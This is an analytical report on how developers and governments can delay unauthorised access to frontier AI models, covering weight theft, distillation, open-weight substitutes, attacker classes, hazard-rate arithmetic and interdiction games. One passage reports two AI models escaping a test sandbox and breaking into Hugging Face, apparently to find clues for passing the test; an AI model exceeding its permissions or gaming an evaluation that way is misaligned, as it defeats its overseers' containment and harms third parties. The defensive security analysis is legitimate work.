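# Delaying unauthorised access to frontier AI models, and where to spend defensive effort

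## Background: what is being protected, and from whom

Delaying unauthorised access to a frontier AI model means postponing when someone without permission can use the model or an equally capable one. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, whose developers sell access to them but keep the models themselves on guarded computers. An unauthorised actor is any person, group, state or AI system that obtains such a model, its capabilities or the means to train one without the consent of those entitled to give it.

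Some of these actors are probably too capable to keep out permanently. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concluded after interviews with some thirty experts that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers and governments can still try to slow outsiders down. How much they can do so depends on what the outsiders are after, which is easier to understand with some idea of how a model is made.

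### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculations, called the architecture. To train the model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights and runs text through it in small pieces called tokens (three English words make about four tokens). At each step, the model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and keeps the resulting weights. A further and usually much cheaper round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

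*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), traces modern AI capabilities largely to compute, data and algorithms. Compute means the specialised chips and the processing they do. The data is mostly text that developers scrape from public sources or buy from commercial aggregators. Algorithms, in this broad sense, are the network design, the data-cleaning methods and the many small tricks that make training work at scale. Staff belong on the list too, because some of that know-how exists only in researchers' heads.

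Running a finished model is called inference. A user sends a request, the chips use the weights to compute a response, and text comes out token by token. Inference therefore needs the weights and suitable chips, but not the training data or the people who did the training. Most customers use a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them exchange text with the model without receiving the weights. The weights should stay in the developer's data centre, but Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some researchers still kept copies on their own machines, a habit she expected to fade.

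### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A frontier model today has very likely cost more, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. Published figures can also omit most of the cost. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for its V3 model, but that covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

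Although training a frontier model is getting more expensive, reaching any fixed level of capability is getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, training a model to the same capability takes an eighth as much compute after two years. An outsider who can make do with an older level of capability therefore pays less the longer they wait.

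Copying is another matter altogether. All the spending on training ends up in one set of weights, which for a model like GPT-4 takes up terabytes of storage, and duplicating a few terabytes costs next to nothing. To use the copy, by RAND's account, a thief needs two more things. One is compute for inference, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. (Low cost per token does not make large-scale use cheap: serving millions of people takes a great many chips.)

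The developer also cannot monitor a thief's requests, and Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning. Once the file has leaked, the developer cannot take it back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. However, the file's large size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and block.

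### What an outsider may be after

Stealing the weights file is the most direct way to get a frontier model. The thief gets the exact model, can run it immediately, and can fine-tune it, all without doing any research. Some goals, such as studying a particular model for weaknesses, require that model's weights.

More often, the outsider wants to use a model for a particular task. Someone looking for software flaws needs a model that is good at finding them, and has no reason to care whose it is. An equivalent capability from another source would be as useful to them as the model file, and there are two well-known ways to get one without breaking into anything.

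The first is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes this as a standard training technique, and companies routinely apply it to their own models. It becomes unauthorised when the owner of the stronger model forbids it. The copy is approximate, and the copier still needs a model to train and chips to train it on.

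The most prominent public allegation is a 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They assess that this shortened development and cut its cost significantly. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so that entry can only concern later versions of DeepSeek's models, if it is right at all. The general charge does not depend on this entry, but the advisory's details need careful reading.

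The second way is to wait for a developer to release a model's weights for anyone to download. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Llama, Mistral and Qwen as examples of these open-weight models, which users can inspect, modify and run themselves. Downloading one breaks no rule, but it counts here because it may give an outsider a capability that another developer was withholding. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, most Chinese developers publish their best models, and China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. That figure summarises dozens of tests and may be well off for any particular task. If it is roughly right, an outsider who can wait about six months for a given capability may need only some hardware to run it.

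The most ambitious outsider wants to be able to train frontier models itself. That takes chips, data and know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how algorithmic insights. They point out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains, while stolen weights give the use of only one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a fine-tuning method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained a lasting advantage in every model they trained afterwards.

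Such a secret can be tiny. Thiergart spoke of a couple of lines of code, and the RAND team of something a person could overhear on the telephone. But a thief who lacks compute, data and engineers can do little with it except sell it to an organisation that has them. The file and the know-how are also not fully separate, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

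### Who the outsiders are

RAND groups attackers into five classes by the size of a single operation, and each of its five security levels for model weights corresponds to one class. The first class is one person with limited skills, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a competent professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fourth is about 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million, and the legal cover and infrastructure of a state. The fifth is 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. Even the fourth class's budget is only about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

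The table below covers six kinds of actor and the three things they might seek. The entries are judgements based on RAND's classes and on what each thing requires of whoever obtains it.

| Actor | Typical means | Weights file | Equivalent capability | Capacity to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunist | One person, days or weeks, up to $10,000 | Only after a serious lapse by the developer | Yes, mainly from open-weight models | No |
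| Criminal group | About ten professionals, months, up to $1 million | Possible where protection is weak | Yes, from open-weight models or stolen accounts | No, but could sell stolen know-how |
| Company | Engineers, chips and a lawful business; may also spy | Possible, at great legal risk | Yes, including by distillation | Yes, if it can get enough chips |
| State | 100 to 1,000 specialists, a year or more, up to $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually through its companies |
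| Insider | Little money, but access already | Yes, if the job gives access to the weights | Often has it at work | Can carry know-how to an employer with chips |
| AI system outside its permissions | Whatever access its operators gave it, plus what it gains | Conceivable | Conceivable, by reaching other models | Unlikely without control of a data centre |

Opportunists differ from other attackers mainly in persistence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, separates opportunistic attackers, who depend on easy access, from sophisticated ones, who can pursue substitutes when a developer withholds a model. Opportunists can still threaten a careless laboratory. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and gullible staff. Exploiting these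 weaknesses would be a step towards theft, but would still leave an attacker far from completing it.

A company and a state may be hard to tell apart. The three agencies think the Chinese government likely knew of the distillation campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. A state can also pass what its intelligence service steals to a company that has the engineers and chips to use it.

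Insiders are already past many of the defences that stop outsiders. RAND puts them in its third class, alongside criminal syndicates, because stopping them takes a comparable investment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the newspaper, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven. If it is true, he was targeting conversations, which can reveal plans and know-how but not model weights. The newspaper also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, so an employee trying to steal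 those details might not have needed a recorder.

The last actor in the table is new. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* describes how two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 during a trial of their hacking ability. They exploited a vulnerability to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, apparently because it might hold clues to passing the test. Nothing in Conger's account suggests that they copied their own weights or tried to. But the incident shows that an AI system can escape its operators' containment and enter another organisation's computers without a human thief directing it. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that laboratories should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because the system already runs in the data centre that holds its weights.

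### A laboratory with one budget

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed security budget and faces one opponent, a well-funded foreign company that wants a model as good as the laboratory's at writing software. In this example, which uses invented figures, the company could break into the laboratory's servers in 12 months, recruit an engineer to steal the weights in 15, or distil the model through paid accounts in 9. It could also wait 18 months for somebody else to publish an open-weight model of the same quality.

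If the laboratory spends its whole budget on securing its servers, a break-in takes 36 months instead of 12, but the company can still get what it wants by distilling the model in 9. If the laboratory instead spends the money on checking its customers' accounts, distillation takes 20 months, but the company can break into the servers after 12. That delays the company by only 3 months, even though distillation takes 11 months longer. Splitting the money between the two might delay the company further, until recruiting the engineer becomes the quickest route. The laboratory can't extend the delay beyond 18 months, because it doesn't control the open-weight release.

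A real laboratory would not know any of these four numbers, and a real opponent could try all four ways at once.

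## What delay means and how it is measured

Before a laboratory can estimate such numbers, even roughly, it has to settle which event it is trying to postpone.

### Delay, denial, deterrence and limiting harm

Delay is different from denial, which would mean that the outsider never gets the capability. The two are easy to confuse, because a defence that doesn't deny access can seem to have failed completely. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He agrees that theft by these states is very hard to prevent, but thinks protecting weights is sometimes worth the effort. *Implications of the AI security gap* also holds that AI companies are a long way from keeping states out, and that their level of security matters anyway.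 Delay is one reason it might matter. If a state needs three years to get through a defence instead of one, the defence has gained two years.

Deterrence makes an outsider less willing to attack. A state that could steal a model may decide that the cost, or the risk of exposure, is too high. In practice, deterrence is hard to separate from delay. When RAND asked experts how likely various attacks were to succeed, it told them to consider the attacker's willingness as well as its ability. A low score could therefore reflect strong defences or a cautious attacker. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker's caution may disappear once the model becomes valuable enough, while the defences stay as strong as they were.

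Limiting harm reduces what an outsider can do after gaining access, for example by repairing the software that a stolen model would help to attack, but does not change when they gain access. RAND lists planning for a stolen model as a separate task from preventing the theft. One sceptical commenter on the LessWrong forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* leaned towards this approach, arguing that security strict enough to stop a leading state would more or less shut an AI company down. The commenter also doubted that companies would prepare for theft, since they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

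### When the clock stops

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* measures the time to effective access, the first moment when an actor can use an adequate substitute for a particular capability. An adequate substitute is any model good enough for what the actor wants to do, within the period that matters to the decision. A model that can find software flaws may be adequate for someone who wants a list of flaws, but not for someone who wants a system that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself.

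General rankings of models are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is adequate for a particular job. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi K3, Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model. Moonshot says it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is right, an outsider who wanted a model only for that job would gain nothing by stealing Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

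Kimi K3 also shows that someone can have a model's weights without being able to use them. Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download on 27 July 2026, but it recommends running the model on a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. The larger version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss needs only one such chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A well-equipped company might have had effective access to Kimi K3 within days, while a small criminal group might still not have it.

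Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a similarly large closed model in March but has no chips that can run it. It gets the use of a suitable cluster in September and has the model working in October, which is when it gains effective access. If the laboratory records only the theft, it will conclude that it has lost everything, and may miss seven months in which it could still have made the chips harder to get or warned likely victims.

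The date of theft can also make the delay look longer than it is. Suppose that in July another developer publishes an adequate model that runs on a single chip the group already owns. The group then gains effective access in July, whether or not the laboratory prevents the theft. A laboratory that counts only thefts would record a success while the group was already using the capability.

Measuring delay also requires a start date. Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, but an outsider can't distil a model through its public API until the developer offers one. The simplest way to compare routes is to measure them all from the same day, such as the day training ends, and count any wait before a route opens as part of that route's time.

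### Stages, prerequisites and routes

The time to effective access depends on how the outsider's tasks fit together, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a rule for each arrangement. If the tasks must be done in sequence, the time is the sum of their durations. If the outsider must complete several prerequisites but can work on them in parallel, it is the duration of the slowest one. If the outsider has several complete routes and needs only one, it is the duration of the quickest route.

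Suppose a thief needs six months to copy a weights file and nine months to obtain chips, and can do both at once. Getting the model to run then takes another month, so the whole route takes ten months. If somebody publishes an adequate open-weight model after seven months, and the thief can run it immediately, effective access comes after seven. Extending the copying from six months to eight would not change either result, and critical-path analysis starts from this observation.

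When the durations are uncertain, a defender can't simply apply these rules to the averages. Suppose two tasks each take six months on average, and each has a constant chance of finishing on any given day, independent of the other. If the outsider needs both, the average wait is nine months, because one of them will often run late. If the outsider needs only one, the average wait is three months, because one of them will often finish early. Brundage makes the same point about attackers without giving figures, noting that they have many ways in and need to succeed only once.

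### A worked example with three routes

A route's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of success on any one day is 0.3 divided by 365. The chance over a whole year is 26% rather than 30%, because a route that succeeds in March can't succeed again in June. At a rate of 1.0 a year, the chance over a year is 63%, and rates can be higher than 1.0.

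With a constant rate λ, the chance that a route has not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, and the average wait is 1/λ. If several routes are independent, the chance that all of them have failed so far is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying powers of e means adding the exponents, so the rates add:

Expected time to access = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Suppose an outsider could get an adequate model by theft (at a rate of 0.3 a year), by distillation (0.5 a year) or from a rival developer's open-weight release (1.0 a year). These rates are invented, and each covers the whole route up to effective access. If each were the only route, theft would take an average of 40 months, distillation 24 and an open-weight release 12.

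| Routes available | Total rate per year | Expected time to access | Chance of access within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1.8 | 6.7 months | 83% |
| No theft | 1.5 | 8.0 months | 78% |
| No distillation | 1.3 | 9.2 months | 73% |
| No open-weight release | 0.8 | 15.0 months | 55% |

Perfect protection against theft would gain only 1.3 months. Theft is the slowest of the three routes, and with all three available it has a one in six chance of coming first (0.3 divided by 1.8). Removing the open-weight route would gain more than eight months, if the laboratory could do it. The table also omits the cost of closing each route, which anyone dividing a budget among them would need to consider.

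The expected time to access can give a defender too much confidence. With all three routes available, the outsider has a 50% chance of gaining access within 4.6 months, two months less than the average. For a defender who needs a fixed period to finish a task, the chance of access within that period is a more useful measure than the average.

### Turning a security claim into a rate

RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. Neither definition includes a probability or a time period, so neither can be used in the formula as it stands.

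"Most" is consistent with a wide range of theft rates. For a top-priority operation lasting two years, the rate is 0.34 a year if 51% of such operations fail, and 0.005 a year, nearly seventy times lower, if 99% fail.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion took SL5 to mean roughly that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The annual rate of theft is the negative natural logarithm of the chance of failure, divided by the number of years. An 80% chance gives 0.223 / 2, or about 0.11 a year, and a 90% chance gives 0.105 / 2, or about 0.05. If theft were the only route, the expected time to access would be between 9 and 19 years.

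In the three-route example, though, cutting the theft rate from 0.3 to that range delays expected access from 6.7 months to between 7.4 and 7.7 months. The laboratory would gain about a month but would need a level of security that nobody has reached. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The sceptical commenter rejected the 80% figure even after the first commenter explained that "top-priority" meant one of the state's three most important cyberattacks of the year, not one of its three most important national goals. The sceptic thinks the rate of theft by such an attacker would stay above 0.11 a year. The disagreement hardly matters to a laboratory whose rivals are about to publish something equivalent. It matters more to a laboratory that is far ahead of everyone else and keeps its model entirely for internal use, because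 the expected delay could be nine years at a rate of 0.11 or a little over three at 0.3.

The commenter's numbers also cover only one state's effort. RAND warns that its success estimates are for single operations, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If three states tried independently, each at the commenter's rates, the combined rate of a first theft would be 0.16 to 0.33 a year. The upper end is slightly higher than the theft rate in the example.

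### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The rate is unlikely to be constant for theft. A constant rate would mean that a model which has survived five years is as exposed as it was on its first day. But an attacker may spend the first months preparing, with almost no chance of success, and then become more dangerous as it learns the system. The defender's repairs could push the rate down again. A route made of several stages will not usually have a constant rate even if each stage does.

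The open-weight route fits the assumption worst. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight systems did about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Access by this route seems to come at a roughly predictable time rather than at random, and the wait is getting shorter.

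To see how much this matters, suppose the open-weight model in the example arrives after exactly 12 months, instead of after 12 months on average. The expected time to access rises from 6.7 months to 8.3, because the release can no longer come early. Eliminating theft then raises it to 9.4. The dates change, but the main lesson of the example still holds, because the gain from perfect weight security is 1.2 months instead of 1.3. For a fuller treatment, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests giving each route its own hazard, or using a Weibull distribution, which lets a rate rise or fall with time.

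Assuming that the routes are independent is a more serious problem, since an outsider who finds one route closed can put more effort into another. Suppose the laboratory prevents all theft and the outsider moves its hacking budget into distillation, raising the distillation rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected time to access is then 7.1 months, and most of the gain is lost. The post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* describes a larger version of this effect. If the loser of a race to build the most advanced AI can steal the winner's weights, winning brings less of an advantage over losing. Securing the weights increases that advantage, so rivals may put more into training their own models. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely and does not estimate its size.

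One event can also speed up several routes at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that disclosing an algorithmic insight could erode a technological lead and lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. A leaked training method might both help the outsider make better use of distilled answers and help a rival finish an open-weight model. If the defender adds up the routes' rates, the leak is counted once for every route it affects.

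Suppose that in the example 0.2 of each route's rate comes from a single shared event that would open all three. The total rate is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 for the separate causes plus 0.2 for the shared one, or 1.4 a year. The expected time to access is 8.6 months, longer than the simple sum gives. But abolishing theft now adds less than three weeks of delay, because the shared event still opens the other two routes. Preventing the shared event would add 1.4 months, about twice as much. When routes have a common cause, the simple sum underestimates the time to access and overestimates the benefit of closing a single route.

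Finally, the arithmetic treats access as all or nothing, but a distilled model may be adequate for one task within months and never adequate for another. The simplest remedy is to run the calculation separately for each purpose, with its own routes and rates. It also needs to be run separately for each scale of use, because chips that can run one copy of a model for a small team can't run the thousands of copies a large operation might need.

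### Why nobody knows the rates

The estimate of a constant rate is the number of successes divided by the total time at risk. There are almost no known thefts by states to count. The one or two known leaks of a leading model that RAND cites involved Meta and Mistral, and neither has been publicly shown to be the work of a state.

An absence of known thefts is not very informative either. Suppose defenders had watched frontier models for a combined 20 years and seen no theft by a state. Even if they were certain they had missed nothing, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to 0.15 thefts a year. They couldn't use it to confirm the commenter's 5 to 11% or to rule out a higher rate.

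Defenders can't be certain they have detected every intrusion. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Combining records from several companies is also a problem, because the companies are not equally well protected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

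The use of one route can also hide how long another would have taken. An outsider who downloads an adequate open-weight model may abandon a theft that would have succeeded three months later. The record then shows no theft, but only because another route was quicker, so it is not evidence of good security.

Expert judgement fills only part of the gap. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of individual attacks from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences. Those scores can help a company decide what to defend against, but they cannot be converted into the yearly chance that a state completes a theft from a well-defended laboratory. The experts also disagreed most where the stakes are highest. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3, two levels below the top, would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously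 hinder the most capable states.

Open-weight releases are much easier to study because developers publish the dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a given kind of actor gets the model working. The gaps between the first three vary a great deal. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, while Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3. Effective access depends on the fourth date, which hardly anyone records. The paper's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, 0.95 a year, is an illustrative assumption.

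Distillation falls in between. A developer can use its customer records to estimate when a suspicious campaign began and how many answers it collected, but only the copier knows when the resulting model became good enough to use.

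## Modelling an opponent's project: critical paths and interdiction

A defender who can't estimate a rate for a route may still know which steps an outsider must take to complete it, in what order, and roughly how long each takes. Project managers have planned from this kind of information since the late 1950s. As Gutin recounts in *Dynamic interdiction games on PERT networks* (2012), a thesis from Imperial College London, the US Navy developed one scheduling method, PERT (project evaluation and review technique), and two researchers independently developed another, the critical path method. The two methods have since merged.

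Since the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have adapted these methods to work out how a defender could make an opponent's project finish as late as possible. They use "interdiction" to mean any action that delays a task, from an embargo to an air strike. For AI models, the relevant actions are mostly security measures, checks on customers and controls on chips.

### Critical path and slack

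A project network shows which tasks must finish before others can start. Take again a thief who pursues a weights file and chips at the same time, but now needs three months for the file, six for the chips and one more to set the model up once both are in hand. (All the figures for this thief are invented.)

The network has two paths from start to finish. Theft followed by set-up takes four months, while getting chips followed by set-up takes seven. The longer path, which planners call the critical path, sets the finish date, so the model is working at month 7.

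Slack is the time a task can slip without delaying the whole project. To find it, a planner works forwards through the network to get each task's earliest possible start, then backwards from the finishing date to get its latest. The thief could begin the theft any time in the next three months and still finish the project at month 7, so the theft has three months' slack, but getting the chips has none.

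If a defender delays one task, the project's finish moves back by the length of the delay minus the task's slack, or not at all if the slack is larger. In this example, making the theft take two months longer doesn't delay the finish, while making it take five months longer delays it by two months. Each month added to getting the chips delays the finish by a month.

Delaying a task off the critical path can postpone a project more than delaying a critical one. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) reports that military planners typically expect the best plan to consist of the critical tasks that can be delayed longest, and gives a simple counterexample. Five tasks of four weeks each form the critical path, and the defender can delay any one of them by two weeks. A sixth task takes 12 weeks and runs alongside the middle three, with two weeks' slack,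 but the defender can delay it by six weeks. Delaying the sixth task uses up its slack and postpones the finish by four weeks, compared with two weeks for delaying a critical task.

The critical path also changes once the defender acts. With the sixth task running late, the three tasks parallel to it have four weeks' slack, so delaying one of them by two weeks no longer delays the project. A defender who ranks the tasks once and then works down the list can waste part of the budget.

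### A game between two planners

An opponent who notices a delay will also change its plans. Brown and colleagues built their model around this response. In their case study, an invented country wants to finish a first small batch of nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and a defender wants to slow it down. The defender moves first, choosing which tasks to delay. The opponent sees this choice and replans by switching to a different technology or paying to speed up some of its tasks. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

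The defender's problem is:

Z* = max over X [ min over D, E, S of S_end ]

The inner part of the expression, "min over D, E, S", is the earliest finishing date the opponent can reach after the defender has acted. S lists the starting times of all the tasks, and the finishing date is S_end, the starting time of a dummy task that marks the end of the project. E lists how many weeks the opponent cuts from each task by spending extra on it. D records which tasks the opponent carries out, which amounts to its choice of technology.

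X is the defender's plan, a list with a 1 for each task the defender delays and a 0 for each it leaves alone. The outer part, "max over X", picks the plan that makes the opponent's earliest finishing date as late as possible. If the data are right, the opponent can't finish before Z*, however well it replans.

Both sides work under constraints. When task j can't start until task i has finished, the starting times must satisfy

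Sⱼ ≥ Sᵢ + dᵢ − Eᵢ + delayᵢ × Xᵢ

where dᵢ is the normal duration of task i and delayᵢ is the time an interdiction adds to it. If the defender leaves task i alone, Xᵢ is 0 and the last term disappears. The opponent has limited money, labour and materials, and can't shorten any task below a fixed minimum. The defender has a budget too, and the interdictions in X must not cost more than it allows.

Brown and colleagues assume that the defender acts only once, before the project begins. In practice it could hold some effort back, watch what the opponent does, and rerun the model as the project goes on. They point out that this can do no worse than the original plan. Their estimates of delay are cautious in that respect.

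Their program takes a plan for the defender and finds the opponent's best reply, which gives a delay the defender can count on. It then looks for the plan that would do best against the replies found so far, which gives an upper limit on the delay any plan could guarantee. It repeats these steps until the two figures are within 5% of each other, or up to 500 times.

### What the case study found

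The invented project has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them. At one point the opponent must choose among three technologies that would do the same job. Brown and colleagues made up the costs and restricted the defender to non-military measures. The table gives their results for an opponent with $380 million to spend.

| Interdictions | Finish under the best plan found (weeks) | Upper limit for any plan (weeks) |
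| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 316 |
| 2 | 350.3 | 350.5 |
| 3 | 352 | 374.3 |
| 4 | 368 | 386.5 |

The first two interdictions delay the project by 90 weeks, or about a third of its original length. The third appears to add almost nothing, but the program stopped before reaching a definite answer, and the true gain could be between about 2 and 24 weeks. With another $100 million, the opponent could finish only about ten weeks sooner after two interdictions.

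Brown and colleagues also tested how much the defender would gain from secrecy, and found that it accounted for only eight weeks of a delay of about 90. An opponent that never noticed two interdictions and kept to its original plan would finish after 356 weeks, while one that knew about them in advance and replanned as well as it could would still need 348. This was a separate comparison, so the figure differs slightly from the one in the table.

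The opponent could recover so little because all three technologies require one type of task, so switching between them did not avoid a delay to it. Every best plan the program found included that task, whatever the size of the budget.

In another variant, the opponent buys its scarcest ingredient instead of making it. It finishes in 208 weeks, only a year sooner, because it still needs about 140 weeks of other preparation before it can use the ingredient. A thief who has a model's weights but no chips to run them on is in a similar position.

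### What the defender has to know

These results depend on Brown and colleagues applying the defender's budget separately to each technology. A budget of one interdiction therefore covers either one task that doesn't depend on the choice of technology or three tasks, one from each technology. They justify this by assuming that the defender will know which technology the opponent chose before it has to act, and will carry out only the interdiction it needs.

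The task that appeared in every best plan comes in three versions, one for each technology. The defender in the model can cover all three with one interdiction, but a defender who had to act without knowing which technology the opponent had chosen would need three, and might do better to spend the budget elsewhere.

Gutin reran the case with a single budget for all the technologies. The first $3 million or so of the defender's spending still delayed the finishing date more per dollar than later spending did. However, Gutin's version has 155 tasks, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

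The laboratory from the earlier example shows how much the rule can matter. Its rival could distil the model in 9 months, break into the servers in 12 or recruit an engineer in 15. If the laboratory has to commit its whole budget to one defence in advance, its best choice is to check customers' accounts to prevent distillation, and the rival breaks in after 12 months. Under Brown and colleagues' rule, the laboratory could count the same money against both distillation and a break-in. The rival's quickest route would then be to recruit the engineer, at 15 months, and the estimated delay would double from three months to six.

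Some routes are easier to detect in time than others. A distillation campaign leaves traces in the developer's customer records, and a government may notice a large order of chips. Theft is harder to detect early because a skilled intruder tries to stay hidden at least until the file has been copied, so a laboratory that waits to learn whether a state has chosen theft may find out too late.

### The thief with a second source

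Suppose the thief described above could instead use an open-weight model that another developer will publish at month 8. It would be good enough for the thief's purpose and would need the same chips and the same month of set-up as the stolen model.

The thief now needs a file from either source, as well as chips and set-up:

Access = max(chips, min(theft, release)) + set-up

With no interdiction, the stolen file arrives at month 3 and the chips at month 6, and access still comes at month 7. The published model matters only when the defender slows the theft, because otherwise the thief already has a file.

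| Measure | First usable file | Chips | Access | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 7 | None |
| Delay theft by 10 months | Month 8 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| Delay chips by 4 months | Month 3 | Month 10 | Month 11 | 4 months |
| Both | Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 11 | 4 months |

Delaying the theft by ten months delays access by only two. The first three months use up slack, and the last five have no effect because the thief has already downloaded the published model by then. Delaying the chips by four months delays access by the full four, since neither the stolen model nor the published one is any use without them. Once the chips are delayed by that much, delaying the theft as well adds nothing.

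The example also suggests why secrecy helped so little in the case study. The thief gets the delayed chips at month 10 whether or not the defender hides the delay. Secrecy could matter more for the theft. A thief who kept trying to steal the file and never noticed the published model would wait until month 14 instead of month 9, though a model that anyone can download is hard to overlook.

The advantage of delaying the chips depends heavily on what the thief's existing hardware can run. If the published model were small enough to run on that hardware, the thief could use it at month 9, and delaying the chips by four months would delay access by only two. A thief who already had the chips would gain access at month 4. Chip controls would then achieve nothing, while delaying the theft by ten months would delay access by five. A defender therefore needs to know which resources a particular outsider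 lacks before choosing which task to target.

### How hard the calculation is

With four numbers, anyone can check every option by hand. Larger networks are harder, and *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) identifies which features make them harder.

In the simplest case, the opponent has one technology and cannot speed up its work, and every interdiction costs the defender the same amount. The defender then only has to find the path through the network that would be longest if the defender spent its budget on the tasks along that path. A computer can do this quickly, even for large projects, by working through the milestones in order and recording the longest path to each one for zero interdictions, one, two and so on.

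If interdictions use different amounts of the defender's budget, choosing among them is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. No known method solves every large case quickly, but the problem is manageable when the budget is a modest whole number. It becomes harder if the opponent can spend resources to speed up tasks. It may be harder still if the opponent can choose between alternative technologies, because evaluating even one plan then requires working out the opponent's best reply, which is itself difficult.

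These results describe the worst case. Each run of the 2009 case study took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop of the time. A developer probably can't break an outsider's project down into anything like 200 tasks, so a lack of reliable task durations will limit the analysis long before computing power does.

### Random durations and a defender who can wait

In the 2009 model, every duration is known. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, make the durations random. They assume that each task finishes at a constant rate, as the routes did in the previous section. They compare a defender who commits to a plan in advance with one who adapts as tasks finish.

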